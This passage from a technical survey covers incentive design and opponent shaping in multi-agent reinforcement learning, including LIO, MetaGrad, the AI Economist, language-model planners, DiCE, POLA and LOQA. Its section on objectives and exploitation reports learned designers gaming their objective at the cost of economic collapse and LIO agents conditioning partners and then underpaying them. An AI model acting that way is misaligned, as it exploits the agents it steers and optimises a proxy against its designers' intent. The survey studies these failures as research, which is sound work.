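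The smallest expected squared gradient norm over *T* rounds shrinks like $d/\sqrt{T}$, where *d* is now the number of leader parameters. If the followers converge exponentially fast, *K* only has to grow logarithmically with *T* and *d*. The leader also avoids saddle points if, at each one, the leader's loss curves downward in some direction. As before, the followers' response must be unique and change smoothly. The dependence on *d* matters most for neural networks. A leader with 100 times as many parameters needs 10,000 times as many rounds for the same bound.

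Maheshwari and colleagues used the method to set road tolls in a model of the Sioux Falls network, without giving the planner data on how many people travel between each pair of places. With only three adaptation steps per round, all 12 runs reached the same level of cost. The algorithm starts travellers on the same routes before they adapt to each of the two toll schedules. This is easy in a simulator, but a city would have to reset its traffic between trials.

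| Work | What the leader needs | Order of derivatives | Follower training per leader step | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kudo and colleagues | follower's policy, values and actions | first | to a best response | stationary point, when the leader sets the environment |
| Kusaka and colleagues | follower's behaviour, reward features, a simulator or model | first | to a best response, plus training of a surrogate | recovery of the rewards up to a constant |
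| Shen and colleagues | follower's rewards | first | to an approximate best response | stationary point of the penalised problem |
| *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* | all followers' cost functions | first | a growing number of gradient steps | approximately stationary equilibrium |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | followers' responses | none | *K* steps for each of two strategies | stationary point |
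| Zhang and colleagues | both agents' rewards during training | first | one update, alongside the leader's | convergence under strong conditions, possibly to a wrong solution |
| Zhong and colleagues | all reward functions | none | none, since the leader computes the response | shrinking average shortfall from the optimum, for myopic followers |

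## How can a designer learn incentives through the agents' own learning?

A leader can also change its followers' rewards. In Escape Room, for example, an agent that needs the door open can reward another agent for holding the lever. This reward enters the follower's gradient directly, so the leader doesn't have to find a strategy, such as tit-for-tat, that makes cooperation worthwhile through its own behaviour. But it still has to learn which actions to reward and by how much, and it benefits only after the follower has learned from the rewards.

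### Learning to Incentivize Others

The agent that Yang and colleagues built, called LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), has two separate parts. Its policy is an ordinary learner that maximises everything the agent receives, including payments from others. Its incentive function is a neural network that takes the agent's observation and the other agents' actions and outputs a reward for each of them, between zero and a fixed maximum. With one giver and one recipient, training goes as follows:

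1. The agents play an episode. The incentive function, with parameters φ, adds its payments to the recipient's rewards from the game.
2. The recipient updates its policy on the combined rewards.
3. The agents play a fresh episode with their updated policies, and the giver records what it earns from the game.
4. The giver adjusts φ to increase those earnings, minus a charge for the payments it made in the first episode.

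The recipient's update in step 2 is an ordinary policy gradient step of size δ:

$$\theta_2'=\theta_2+\delta\sum_t G_t(\varphi)\,\nabla_{\theta_2}\log\pi_2(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $G_t(\varphi)$ is the recipient's return from step *t* onwards, payments included. The giver's parameters enter the update only through this return, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\varphi V_1(\theta_1',\theta_2')=\delta\sum_t \nabla_\varphi G_t(\varphi)\,\Big[\nabla_{\theta_2}\log\pi_2(a_t\mid s_t)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_2'}V_1(\theta_1',\theta_2')\Big]$$

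The term in square brackets is one number for each action the recipient took. It is positive if making that action more likely would raise the giver's earnings in the fresh episode. The giver therefore increases the payments that reinforce helpful actions and reduces those that reinforce harmful ones. With several recipients, the giver adds up one such gradient for each, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of recipients.

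Unlike LOLA's gradient, LIO's has no direct term, because the payments change the giver's earnings from the game only through what the recipient learns. LIO also measures the result after the recipient has actually updated, whereas LOLA predicts the update. Yang and colleagues tested a variant that reused the first episode instead of playing a new one. In this variant, the giver earned less, its results varied more, and it paid more than it needed to.

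### Why payments can disappear before they work

An ordinary learner fails to discover when to reward others if it is simply given an extra action, "give reward". A small example, with numbers like those in Escape Room, shows why. In each episode the recipient either cooperates, which lowers its own reward by 1, or doesn't. Cooperation is worth 10 to the giver, which transfers *r* of its reward to the recipient in return. The recipient cooperates with probability *p* = σ(θ), where σ is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$.

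The giver's expected return within one episode is 10*p* − *rp*. The recipient's policy is fixed during the episode, so raising *r* by one unit lowers this return by *p*. An ordinary learner's updates reflect only this loss, so it learns to give nothing. The benefit appears in later episodes, after the recipient has updated, and nothing in those episodes' rewards connects it to the reward given earlier.

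LIO's gradient includes the benefit. The recipient expects to earn *p*(*r* − 1), so with a step size of 1 its update is

$$\theta'=\theta+p(1-p)(r-1)$$

Suppose *r* = 1, which makes the recipient indifferent. A marginal unit of payment raises θ′ at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), and raising θ′ increases the probability of cooperation next time at the same rate. Cooperation is worth 10 to the giver, so the gain is 10[*p*(1 − *p*)]². The cost is *p*.

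| Probability of cooperating | Gain from one more unit | Cost of one more unit | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.1 | shrinks |
| 0.3 | 0.441 | 0.3 | grows |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | grows |
| 0.7 | 0.441 | 0.7 | shrinks |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.9 | shrinks |

When the recipient rarely cooperates, the payment shrinks before it has had time to change the recipient's behaviour. The recipient then loses by cooperating, so it cooperates even less. Yet paying slightly more than 1 in every episode would eventually make the recipient cooperate almost always, and the giver would keep nearly 9 per episode. The calculation does not include this later gain because it subtracts the full payment from the benefit of only one update.

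Yang and colleagues met the same problem. Early in training, the charge for giving pushed the payments towards zero before either agent had learned what the payments did. They multiplied the charge by a small weight and found that 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well. With a weight of 0.001, the charge at *p* = 0.1 falls from 0.1 to 0.0001 and the payment grows. In the example, the gain is proportional to the recipient's step size, so a recipient that learns more slowly needs a smaller weight. Without a charge, the giver can keep making payments that serve no purpose. Yang and colleagues also forced every agent to keep trying all its actions occasionally, so that recipients would come across the payments.

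### What LIO agents learned

Across 20 runs of Escape Room, LIO agents came close to the best possible total reward, which is 9 with two agents and 8 with three. Learners with a "give reward" action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs, as did those of LOLA agents with the same action. LIO agents that had to estimate each other's parameters from behaviour also succeeded, but more slowly.

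Yang and colleagues also tried a giver that treats many of the recipient's episodes as one long episode of its own and learns from its average reward at the end. This lets an ordinary learner learn from the effect of the incentives it gives. The total reward improved, but much more gradually than with LIO, even though the recipient was a simple, fast learner.

In Cleanup with two LIO agents, one stayed at the river and cleaned, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total reward approached that of a single controller trained to run both agents. Ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

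Yang and colleagues tested the harvester's incentive function on scripted partners at different points in training to see which actions it rewarded. For much of training, it gave much larger rewards for removing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes it rewarded misses too, probably because its real partner no longer missed and the network was no longer trained on examples of the difference. An incentive function is therefore reliable only for behaviour that the recipients still show. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) similarly notes that LIO needs time and fresh experience to adapt its incentives when the game's own rewards change. It also notes that LIO assumes full observability.

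Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in a version of the prisoner's dilemma without memory or a penalty for giving rewards. One agent's cooperation always increases the other's payoff by 2, so each agent keeps raising the reward it gives for cooperation and lowering the reward it gives for defection. Once the difference between these two rewards exceeds 1, an agent gets a higher total reward by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other agent does.

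The outcome is unequal when only one agent can give incentives. Paired with a plain policy gradient learner, the LIO agent gave its partner incentives to cooperate while defecting itself. Excluding incentives, their combined reward was close to −3, which in this game means about 0 for the LIO agent and −3 for its partner.

### One designer for all the agents

LIO's predecessor was a central planner. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, added a planning agent to two-player games. It observes both players' actions, hands out rewards or punishments, and tries to maximise *V*, the sum of the players' original rewards. Its payments don't count towards *V*, so an ordinary gradient with respect to its parameters is zero. Baumann and colleagues therefore let it look one learning step ahead, as LOLA does:

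$$\Delta\varphi\ \propto\ \sum_i \delta_i\,\big(\nabla_\varphi\nabla_{\theta_i}V_i^{\text{total}}\big)\,\nabla_{\theta_i}V$$

Here $\delta_i$ is player *i*'s step size and $V_i^{\text{total}}$ is that player's return, including the planner's payments. This is LOLA's shaping term summed over the players, with everyone's welfare in place of the leader's own return.

Baumann and colleagues tested the planner on the one-round prisoner's dilemma and two related games. In Chicken, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. In Stag Hunt, cooperating is best if the other player also cooperates, but risky because the other player might defect. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation after training, averaged over ten runs.

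| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Planner, then switched off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner that can only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner that estimates its gradient from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

Cooperation continued without the planner only in Stag Hunt, where it is already an equilibrium of the original game. In the other games the planner has to stay, but the total reward and punishment it hands out becomes small. While cooperation is rare, rewarding it takes less intervention than punishing defection. Once cooperation is common, the planner switches to punishing defection, and it seldom has to carry out the punishment.

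The last row is the most relevant to larger games, where nobody can compute the gradient from a formula. In that row, the planner achieved less cooperation in every game and handed out four to eleven times as much per round.

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* extends the central designer to larger games with a method called MetaGrad. Like LIO, MetaGrad differentiates through the agents' real updates and measures welfare in a fresh episode. To save time, the agents learn from that episode in the next round. In Escape Room with five agents, two of whom are needed at the lever, the designer's best score is about 26, because three agents collect 10 each, two lose 1 each, and the designer gives those two slightly more than 1 each. With ten agents and five at the lever, the best score is about 40. MetaGrad came close to both scores. A designer trained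 by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the random seed on which its settings had been tuned.

### Taxes in a simulated economy

A designer can use ordinary reinforcement learning if the agents respond within the episode. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *The AI Economist*, using a simulated economy called Gather-Trade-Build. Four or ten agents with different skills collect materials, trade them and build houses for income. At the start of each of ten tax years, a planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares.

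Zheng and colleagues train the planner without differentiating through the agents' learning, by preparing the agents in stages. They introduce the penalty for labour gradually, then expose the agents to almost random tax rates, and only later let the planner fully optimise the rates. By then the agents have practised under many tax schedules and can see the current one, so they change their behaviour as soon as the rates change. The planner's reward in the same episode therefore reflects its choice of rates, which is the feedback that a "give reward" action lacks. The agents and the planner continue to learn together, so this procedure doesn't guarantee a Stackelberg equilibrium.

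Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to taxation. In a one-step economy that satisfies the formula's assumptions, the planner found nearly the same rates. In one version of Gather-Trade-Build with four agents, the planner improved on the formula by 8% when the objective was a weighted sum of the agents' utilities and by 12% when it was equality multiplied by productivity, even though the agents learned ways to lower their tax bills. The formula does worse in this setting because it leaves out how agents affect one another, for example through trade. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying the results to any real economy.

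It is uncertain how robust the advantage is. MetaGrad's developers rebuilt the planner from its published description and ran it on a smaller map. Even with staged training, their version never ended up outperforming fixed rates modelled on US federal taxes, which they attribute to the difficulty of tuning the stages. MetaGrad outperformed both without staging, and with staging it still beat the rebuilt planner in every run and the US rates in three of four. Its advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning was much smaller here than in Escape Room. Agents in this economy earn something under any tax schedule, so even a poor designer gets some feedback, whereas in Escape Room a payment slightly below 1 achieves nothing.

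### Language models as policymakers

In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) question whether designers need such elaborate training. They removed the planner's observations of the economy from the AI Economist, and MetaGrad's observations of the agents in Escape Room, and performance didn't change. Both methods train a network to adjust incentives to circumstances, but in these games a few fixed incentive values work equally well.

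Gasztowtt and colleagues therefore asked a language model for the numbers directly. The prompt describes the game and lists the policies tried so far with their results, and the model proposes the next one. The agents then train under that policy before it is scored. The test games were a version of Cleanup with seven agents, an Escape Room in which the working lever changes from episode to episode, and Harvest, where apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. The table gives the designer's final score and, in brackets, the number of evaluation steps it took to settle, not counting the agents' training. The bandit is a simple method that mostly repeats the best policy found so far and sometimes tries another at random.

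| Designer | Harvest | Cleanup | Escape Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46.4 (36,000) | 35.6 (90,000) | 25.3 (32) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.4 (51,000) | 39.2 (89,000) | 24.4 (34) |
| AI Economist | 44.7 (984,000) | 43.9 (2,465,000) | 23.5 (5,050) |
| Bandit | 44.0 (587,000) | 38.2 (2,003,000) | 24.0 (4,840) |
| MetaGrad | 16.5 (never settled) | 16.4 (never settled) | 2.5 (never settled) |

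The language models needed far fewer trials. Much of their advantage came from what they already knew, since they did significantly worse when the prompt left out the description of the game. But they were too cautious, and both tended to make small changes to earlier proposals instead of trying something very different. In Cleanup, where a high payment for cleaning works best, Gemini often stopped at a lower one. Both models were small even by 2024 standards, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models would achieve.

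MetaGrad failed, though the comparison didn't suit it. The other designers were scored against agents that had trained for many episodes under each policy. Differentiating through that much training would have taken too much memory and computation, so MetaGrad's agents trained for only one episode at a time. In the modified Escape Room, when giving was free, MetaGrad raised the payments for both the lever and the door to their maximum. When giving had a cost, all payments fell to zero before it could learn which lever mattered, as in the worked example at *p* = 0.1. In Cleanup, its initial payments also rewarded doing nothing useful. The agents stopped moving, and after that their updates carried almost no information about better incentives.

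In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) use language models for the workers as well as the planner. A hundred workers, each with a written biography and a skill level drawn from US census data, choose how many hours to work. The planner proposes new tax rates once per tax year. When the year lasted 8 or 16 steps, the workers hadn't finished adjusting before the rates changed again, and welfare reached less than 65% of its optimum. With 128 steps it reached 90%, and a longer year brought no further gain.

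The planner's final tax schedule raised welfare by 93% over US rates, while a schedule found by systematically varying the rates raised it by 114%. In their abstract, Karten and colleagues claim an improvement over Saez's approach, but the Saez schedules did better in their direct comparisons.

### Newer designers that need less differentiation

Several methods from 2026 avoid differentiating through learning steps. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, start with a network that already predicts the equilibrium of any game up to a certain size. They place a designer network in front of it to change the game's payoffs, and train the designer by differentiating through the predicted equilibrium. One trained designer handles a whole class of problems, so it doesn't need retraining for each new game. They applied the method to contracts,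 machine scheduling and finding payoffs that produce a given equilibrium, with two to sixteen actions per player.

A game can have many Nash equilibria, and some can vanish when the payoffs change slightly, which would leave the designer without a usable derivative. Thoma and colleagues therefore use correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. They select the most random of these equilibria, which is unique. If the players tolerate a tiny loss from obeying, this equilibrium also changes smoothly almost everywhere as the payoffs change. The method assumes that the players reach this equilibrium, and it covers only games in which everyone acts once.

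In *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe a planner that adjusts incentives using only the gradient of the social cost, which measures how much each agent's action adds to that cost. The planner doesn't need to know the agents' private costs or the derivative of their response to the incentives. If an action is harmful, the charge on it rises and the agent does less of it. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that this always improves the planner's objective, whatever the agents' private costs, and that it reaches the social optimum for any learning rule that stays close to equilibrium while the incentives change slowly.

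A planner can also learn the agents' preferences while it steers them. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) shows that, under a convexity condition, the planner needs to give each agent just a fixed amount plus a rate that depends only on that agent's own action. The planner estimates the agents' preferences from their responses, and its average loss relative to a planner that knew those preferences from the start shrinks to zero.

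### Objectives, budgets and exploitation

A designer that learns quickly can also exploit its own objective. In one run of the simulated economy, MetaGrad's reward was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity reacts slowly to taxes, but equality rises at once when the designer taxes the most skilled agents heavily and shares out the revenue. By episode 1,300 the designer had made incomes almost equal, and its score peaked. The skilled agents then worked less, and activity reached its lowest point around episode 8,900. The designer eventually found better tax rates, but a government couldn't let its economy collapse while it learned which rates work.

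The choice of objective also determines which outcomes count as success, and training cannot settle that choice. In the first version of the results, published in *The AI Economist* (2020), the planner raised equality by 47% compared with an economy without taxes, while productivity fell by 11%. This is a large success under the planner's objective, the product of the two, which rose by 31%, but it would be a failure if the objective were productivity alone. The other objective that Zheng and colleagues used weights each agent's utility by the inverse of its income before tax, so the utility of an agent that earns 20 counts five times as much as that of one that earns 100.

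Karten and colleagues let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly elected each other and kept the third about a quarter worse off.

Budgets limit what a designer can achieve. With unlimited funds, Baumann and colleagues' planner could pay each player the sum of the others' rewards, so that everyone would want the same outcome. If the planner can only move rewards between players, it can't make mutual cooperation in Stag Hunt more attractive to both players, or mutual defection less attractive to both. Its average there was 69%, with a spread between runs consistent with about seven successes and three failures. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) shows that balancing the budget exactly need not prevent the best outcome. For games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, it derives all the incentives of a simple linear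 form that make the social optimum the only equilibrium while the payments sum to zero.

LIO has no budget in this sense. Payments have a weight of 0.001 in the objective for its incentive function, so a payment of 1 counts as a loss of 0.001. A LIO agent could therefore learn to make payments that cost more than they bring in. This does no harm in Escape Room, because opening the door is worth far more than the payment.

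Incentives can also leave the recipient worse off than if it had received none. Yang and colleagues tested an Escape Room in which only one agent can use the door and only the other can pull the lever. A LIO agent at the door earned close to the maximum of 10. The agent at the lever, a plain policy gradient learner, averaged less than zero, although it could have scored zero by staying where it was. The LIO agent had rewarded it enough to establish the habit of pulling the lever, then gave it rewards smaller than the penalty for pulling.

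The recipient is slow to unlearn such a habit because, as in the earlier example, its update is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is tiny when it almost always cooperates. If the payment drops from 1 to 0.5 when *p* is 0.99, the recipient needs about 190 updates of size 1 before *p* falls to 0.9, and it loses half a point each time it cooperates. Real training uses smaller step sizes, so this takes proportionally longer.

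Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prevent an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others. LIO's recipients have to accept every payment and learn from it. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more capable recipient could judge the giver's behaviour and decide which payments to accept.

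## Why are gradients through learning noisy, costly and sensitive to how a policy is written?

LOLA, LIO and MetaGrad differentiate through another agent's learning step. With neural networks and sampled episodes, the derivatives are noisy, the simulated updates use a lot of memory, and the resulting gradient depends on how the follower's policy is parametrised. Some researchers have corrected the derivative, and others have replaced the follower's update with something easier to differentiate.

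### Noise in the second derivative

A LOLA leader estimates the mixed second derivatives in its shaping term by multiplying the follower's reward by two sums of log-probability gradients, one for its own actions and one for the follower's. Both sums get noisier as the episode gets longer, and multiplying them compounds the noise.

Suppose that at every step each agent picks one of two actions by tossing a fair coin, and that each agent has a single parameter, the log-odds of the first action. At step 100 the follower receives a reward of 1 or −1 at random, whatever the agents have done, so every true derivative is zero. Each action adds ½ or −½ to its agent's sum of log-probability derivatives, which has a standard deviation of 5 after 100 steps. One episode's estimate of an ordinary policy gradient is the reward times one agent's sum, so its standard deviation is also 5. The estimate of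 the mixed second derivative multiplies the reward by both agents' sums, so its standard deviation is 5 × 5 = 25. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes 100 episodes for the ordinary gradient and 2,500 for the second derivative. If the reward comes at step 200 instead, the ordinary gradient needs twice as many episodes and the second derivative needs four times as many.

### Getting the right derivative from software

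Reinforcement learning programs usually compute the policy gradient by differentiating a surrogate objective, in which recorded returns multiply the log-probabilities of the agent's actions. This gives the correct first derivative, but the leader must also differentiate the follower's update with respect to the leader's own parameters. Those parameters affected the update only through the actions that the agents sampled. The recorded returns are plain numbers, so the software treats them as constants that don't depend on the leader and computes a shaping term of zero. LIO avoids this because its payments are outputs of the giver's network, so the recipient's return depends explicitly on that network's parameters.

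Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, solve the problem by multiplying the reward at each step *t* by a factor that always equals 1 but has the right derivatives:

$$m_t=\exp\big(\ell_t-\bar\ell_t\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \ell_t=\sum_{l\le t}\big[\log\pi_1(a_l\mid s_l)+\log\pi_2(b_l\mid s_l)\big]$$

Here $a_l$ and $b_l$ are the leader's and the follower's actions at step *l*, and $\bar\ell_t$ is a copy of $\ell_t$ that the software treats as a constant. Differentiating $m_t$ gives $m_t\nabla\ell_t$, which still contains $m_t$, so the software can differentiate it again. Differentiating once with respect to $\theta_2$ and once with respect to $\theta_1$ reproduces LOLA's product of two sums, so nobody has to derive the formula by hand. Foerster and colleagues prove that the derivatives are correct on average at every order.

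They also show that the surrogate method can fail with a single agent. Suppose that *x* is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, and that the payoff is 1 − θ when *x* is 1 and 1 + θ when it is 0. The expected payoff is 1 + θ − 2θ², which peaks at θ = 0.25 and has a second derivative of −4. Applying the surrogate method twice gives −2 instead, because it drops the term in which θ changes both the payoff and the sampling. Newton's method, which divides the slope by the second derivative, reaches the peak in one step if it uses −4. Using −2 doubles the step, so a run that starts at θ = 0.4 alternates between 0.4 and 0.1 forever. Rewards with an entropy bonus have the same structure, because they also depend directly on the policy's parameters.

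With DiCE, LOLA agents learned to cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma from batches of 64 episodes. The original LOLA had used batches of about 4,000 and did not learn stably with 64. The estimator may not explain all of the improvement, because the DiCE version also differentiates the follower's step directly instead of using the Taylor expansion.

DiCE gives the correct average but can still be noisy. In the coin-tossing example, subtracting the average reward doesn't help, because the average is already zero. A critic would help, since it replaces the random reward with its expected value. Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster (2019), in *Loaded DiCE*, rearrange the objective so that it can use a critic's advantages $A_t$:

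$$\sum_t\gamma^t\,(m_t-m_{t-1})\,A_t$$

The derivative estimates are correct on average if the critic is exact, but an inaccurate critic biases them. In small random environments with an exact critic, they approached the true derivatives much faster than DiCE's estimates did, up to the third order.

Farquhar and colleagues also reduce noise by giving less weight to older actions when they compute higher derivatives. An action taken *n* steps ago has weight $\lambda^n$. In two single-agent control tasks, λ = 1 was too noisy, and a small positive λ gave noticeably faster learning in one of them. For shaping, a small λ has the drawback of shrinking the part of the leader's gradient that rewards reciprocity, which wouldn't show up in those tasks. The estimated follower update is a first derivative, so λ doesn't affect it. But the leader's gradient also needs the derivative of that update with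 respect to the leader's parameters, and the part that rewards reciprocity comes from products of a follower's earlier action and the leader's later reply. At λ = 0 these products vanish, so the gradient leaves out how the leader's replies change what the follower learns. At λ = 0.9, a reply that takes five steps keeps 59% of its weight.

### Long chains of updates

A leader that anticipates several follower updates has to simulate them in sequence, because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Each update also needs a fresh batch of episodes, since the follower's policy has changed. To differentiate back through the chain, the software stores the intermediate results of every update, so ten updates take about ten times as much memory as one.

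The derivative can also explode. If both agents keep learning, the effect of the current parameters on the parameters *n* updates later is a product of *n* matrices, one for each joint update. If the matrices keep stretching some direction even slightly, the product grows exponentially with *n*. In the toy game with payoffs *xy* and −*xy*, each naive update with a step size of 0.1 moves any two parameter settings about 0.5% further apart. The gap grows by 28% over 50 updates, by a factor of 145 over 1,000, and by a factor of about 60 billion over 5,000. The leader's gradient and any sampling noise grow with it.

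Where joint learning converges, the derivative shrinks towards zero instead. If both firms in the market learn naively with a step size of 0.1, the effect of any change in their starting outputs shrinks by at least 10% per update, and less than 0.003% is left after 100 updates. Differentiating through those updates therefore gives the leader almost no information about its first output, since both firms end up at 4 units wherever they start. The earlier unrolling gave a response slope of −0.5 because the leader held its output fixed while the follower learned.

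Short chains keep both problems manageable but leave out slower effects. Implicit differentiation needs no chain, but it does need the inverse Hessian.

### The same policy with different parameters

A gradient step also depends on the units in which the parameters are measured. Suppose that a follower cooperates with probability *p* = σ(*k*φ), where σ is the logistic function, φ is the follower's parameter and *k* is a fixed number. Its log-odds of cooperating are *z* = *k*φ. The gradient with respect to φ is *k* times the gradient with respect to *z*, and a step in φ moves *z* by another factor of *k*:

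$$\Delta z=k\,\Delta\varphi=\eta\,k^2\,\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial z}$$

Doubling *k* therefore quadruples the response that the leader anticipates, although the follower's present policy is exactly the same.

In the two-firm market, such a change of units can eliminate the leader's profit. If the follower's parameter counts pairs of units, so that *y* = 2φ, a leader with a look-ahead rate of 0.25 behaves as it would have with a rate of 1 before the change. It expands to 12 units and earns nothing, instead of settling at 4.8 units with a profit of 17.28, even though the follower's best response to each output is the same.

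Neural networks make this worse, because a gradient step that changes behaviour in one situation also changes it in others, in ways that depend on the weights. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* gives an example in which two networks with the same structure and policy but different weights have very different policies after a single LOLA update. A leader that fits a model to the follower's behaviour has to choose a parametrisation for that model, so its update depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

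### Measuring the step between policies

The paper's remedy is Proximal LOLA, or POLA. An ordinary gradient step maximises a straight-line approximation of the return minus a penalty on the squared distance that the parameters move. POLA keeps the actual return and penalises the distance between the old and new policies. For the follower's anticipated step, this gives

$$\theta_2'(\theta_1)=\arg\max_{\theta}\Big[V_2(\theta_1,\theta)-\beta_{\text{in}}\,D\big(\pi_{\theta_2},\pi_{\theta}\big)\Big]$$

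where *D* measures how much the action probabilities of two policies differ. The leader then chooses its own policy by maximising $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2'(\theta_1))$ minus a similar penalty. Only policies enter these two problems, so networks that behave alike before the update also behave alike after it, provided that each maximum is unique.

If *D* is the squared change in output, the follower's anticipated response slope in the market is −1/(2 + 2β_in). This slope is never steeper than the true −0.5, however small the penalty, so the leader can't overshoot as LOLA did. The leader still has to choose β_in, and a large value makes it underestimate the response.

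These problems usually can't be solved exactly, so the practical versions take repeated gradient steps and are only approximately invariant. One version, outer POLA, keeps an ordinary gradient step for the follower and applies the new penalty only to the leader. The researchers tested it on the memory-one prisoner's dilemma with three kinds of policy: one with a parameter per situation, a neural network, and a "mixed" policy with five parameters. In the mixed policy, the parameter for having just cooperated with a defector also moves the log-odds in the other four situations, twice as far and in the opposite direction, but the five parameters can still express any memory-one policy. The table gives the average probability of cooperating after training, over 20 runs.

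| | First round | Both cooperated | Only the other cooperated | Only the other defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LOLA, separate parameters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, mixed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| POLA, separate parameters | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
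| POLA, network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| POLA, mixed | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

With mixed parameters, LOLA agents learned almost the reverse of tit-for-tat and cooperated only after the other agent had exploited them. POLA stayed much closer to tit-for-tat throughout, although its networks often cooperated after the other agent defected.

In the prisoner's dilemma with recurrent networks that remember the whole game, LOLA agents often learned to defect. POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and defected against a player that always defects. In Coin Game, POLA agents came close to the best cooperative score, while LOLA agents quickly learned to defect. This LOLA result isn't directly comparable with the 80% in the original experiments, because the researchers used different networks and fixed a bug that gave every tie to the red agent.

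In Coin Game, each POLA update took 1.2 million episodes. An update consisted of 200 steps by the leader, and each step needed three batches of 2,000 episodes, two for simulated follower steps and one for the leader's own gradient.

### Influencing the follower's action values

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, don't simulate the follower's update at all. They assume that the follower prefers actions with higher values according to a fixed formula:

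$$\hat\pi_2(b\mid s)=\frac{\exp Q_2(s,b)}{\sum_{b'}\exp Q_2(s,b')}$$

$Q_2(s,b)$ is the follower's expected return after action *b*, given how both agents currently play. The entropy-regularised follower of Kudo and colleagues has a policy of the same form, but its values assume that it plays optimally afterwards.

The leader affects these values through its later actions. If it retaliates against defection, the value of defecting falls, and under the assumption the follower defects less. The leader's gradient therefore gains a second term:

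$$\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A^1_t\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)+\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\hat\pi_2(b_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

$A^1_t$ is the leader's advantage. The second term is zero in an ordinary policy gradient, because the follower's policy doesn't depend on the leader's parameters. Here the follower's policy depends on them through $Q_2$, and the leader can estimate this dependence with another policy gradient that uses the follower's rewards.

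In the simplified prisoner's dilemma, where the leader cooperates with probability *p* after cooperation and *q* after defection, the follower gains 2(*p* − *q*) − 1 more by cooperating than by defecting. The follower's assumed probability of cooperating is *c* = σ(2(*p* − *q*) − 1), which is 0.27 when *p* and *q* are both one half. At that point, differentiating the leader's return through this formula gives a gradient of about 0.52 for *p* and −1.52 for *q*. The leader moves towards tit-for-tat, as it did with LOLA, but without a look-ahead rate or a simulated update.

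The formula instead depends on the scale of the rewards. Against tit-for-tat, the assumed follower still defects 27% of the time. Multiplying all rewards by five reduces this to less than 1%, although the game is strategically the same. The leader also no longer accounts for how quickly the follower learns, since the assumed policy adjusts as soon as the values change. Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that LOQA can't shape agents that don't act on such values, and that it requires a finite set of actions. The leader also needs the follower's rewards to estimate $Q_2$.

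On the standard 3 × 3 Coin Game grid, LOQA agents averaged a reward of 0.3 per step when playing each other, compared with 0.35 for agents that always cooperate. They lost only 0.05 per step to an agent that always defects. Training took at most two hours on one processor, compared with eight for POLA. LOQA still needed Loaded DiCE, because plain policy gradient estimates of the follower's values were too noisy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents retaliated less after cooperating for a long time, because the episodes no longer contained defections to learn from.

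On larger grids, retaliation takes more steps and agents rarely discover it by chance. All three LOQA runs reached a demanding standard on grids up to 6 × 6, and two did on the 7 × 7 grid. No POLA or M-FOS run reached it on any grid larger than 3 × 3. The comparison somewhat favours LOQA, however, because Aghajohari and colleagues set the standard with LOQA's higher returns in mind, gave LOQA a larger batch on these grids, and kept the other methods' published settings for every grid size.

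### A product of advantages

Duque and colleagues start from the same assumption, with the follower's values scaled by a factor β, and simplify the gradient until it contains only standard quantities. They also assume that the follower learns to maximise its own return, so that it responds when its values change.

The logarithm of the assumed policy is $\beta Q_2(s,b)$ minus the logarithm of the denominator. The denominator is the same for all the follower's actions in a given state, and the leader's advantages average to zero in that state, so the denominator contributes nothing on average. The shaping term is then the leader's advantage at each step times $\beta\nabla_{\theta_1}Q_2$.

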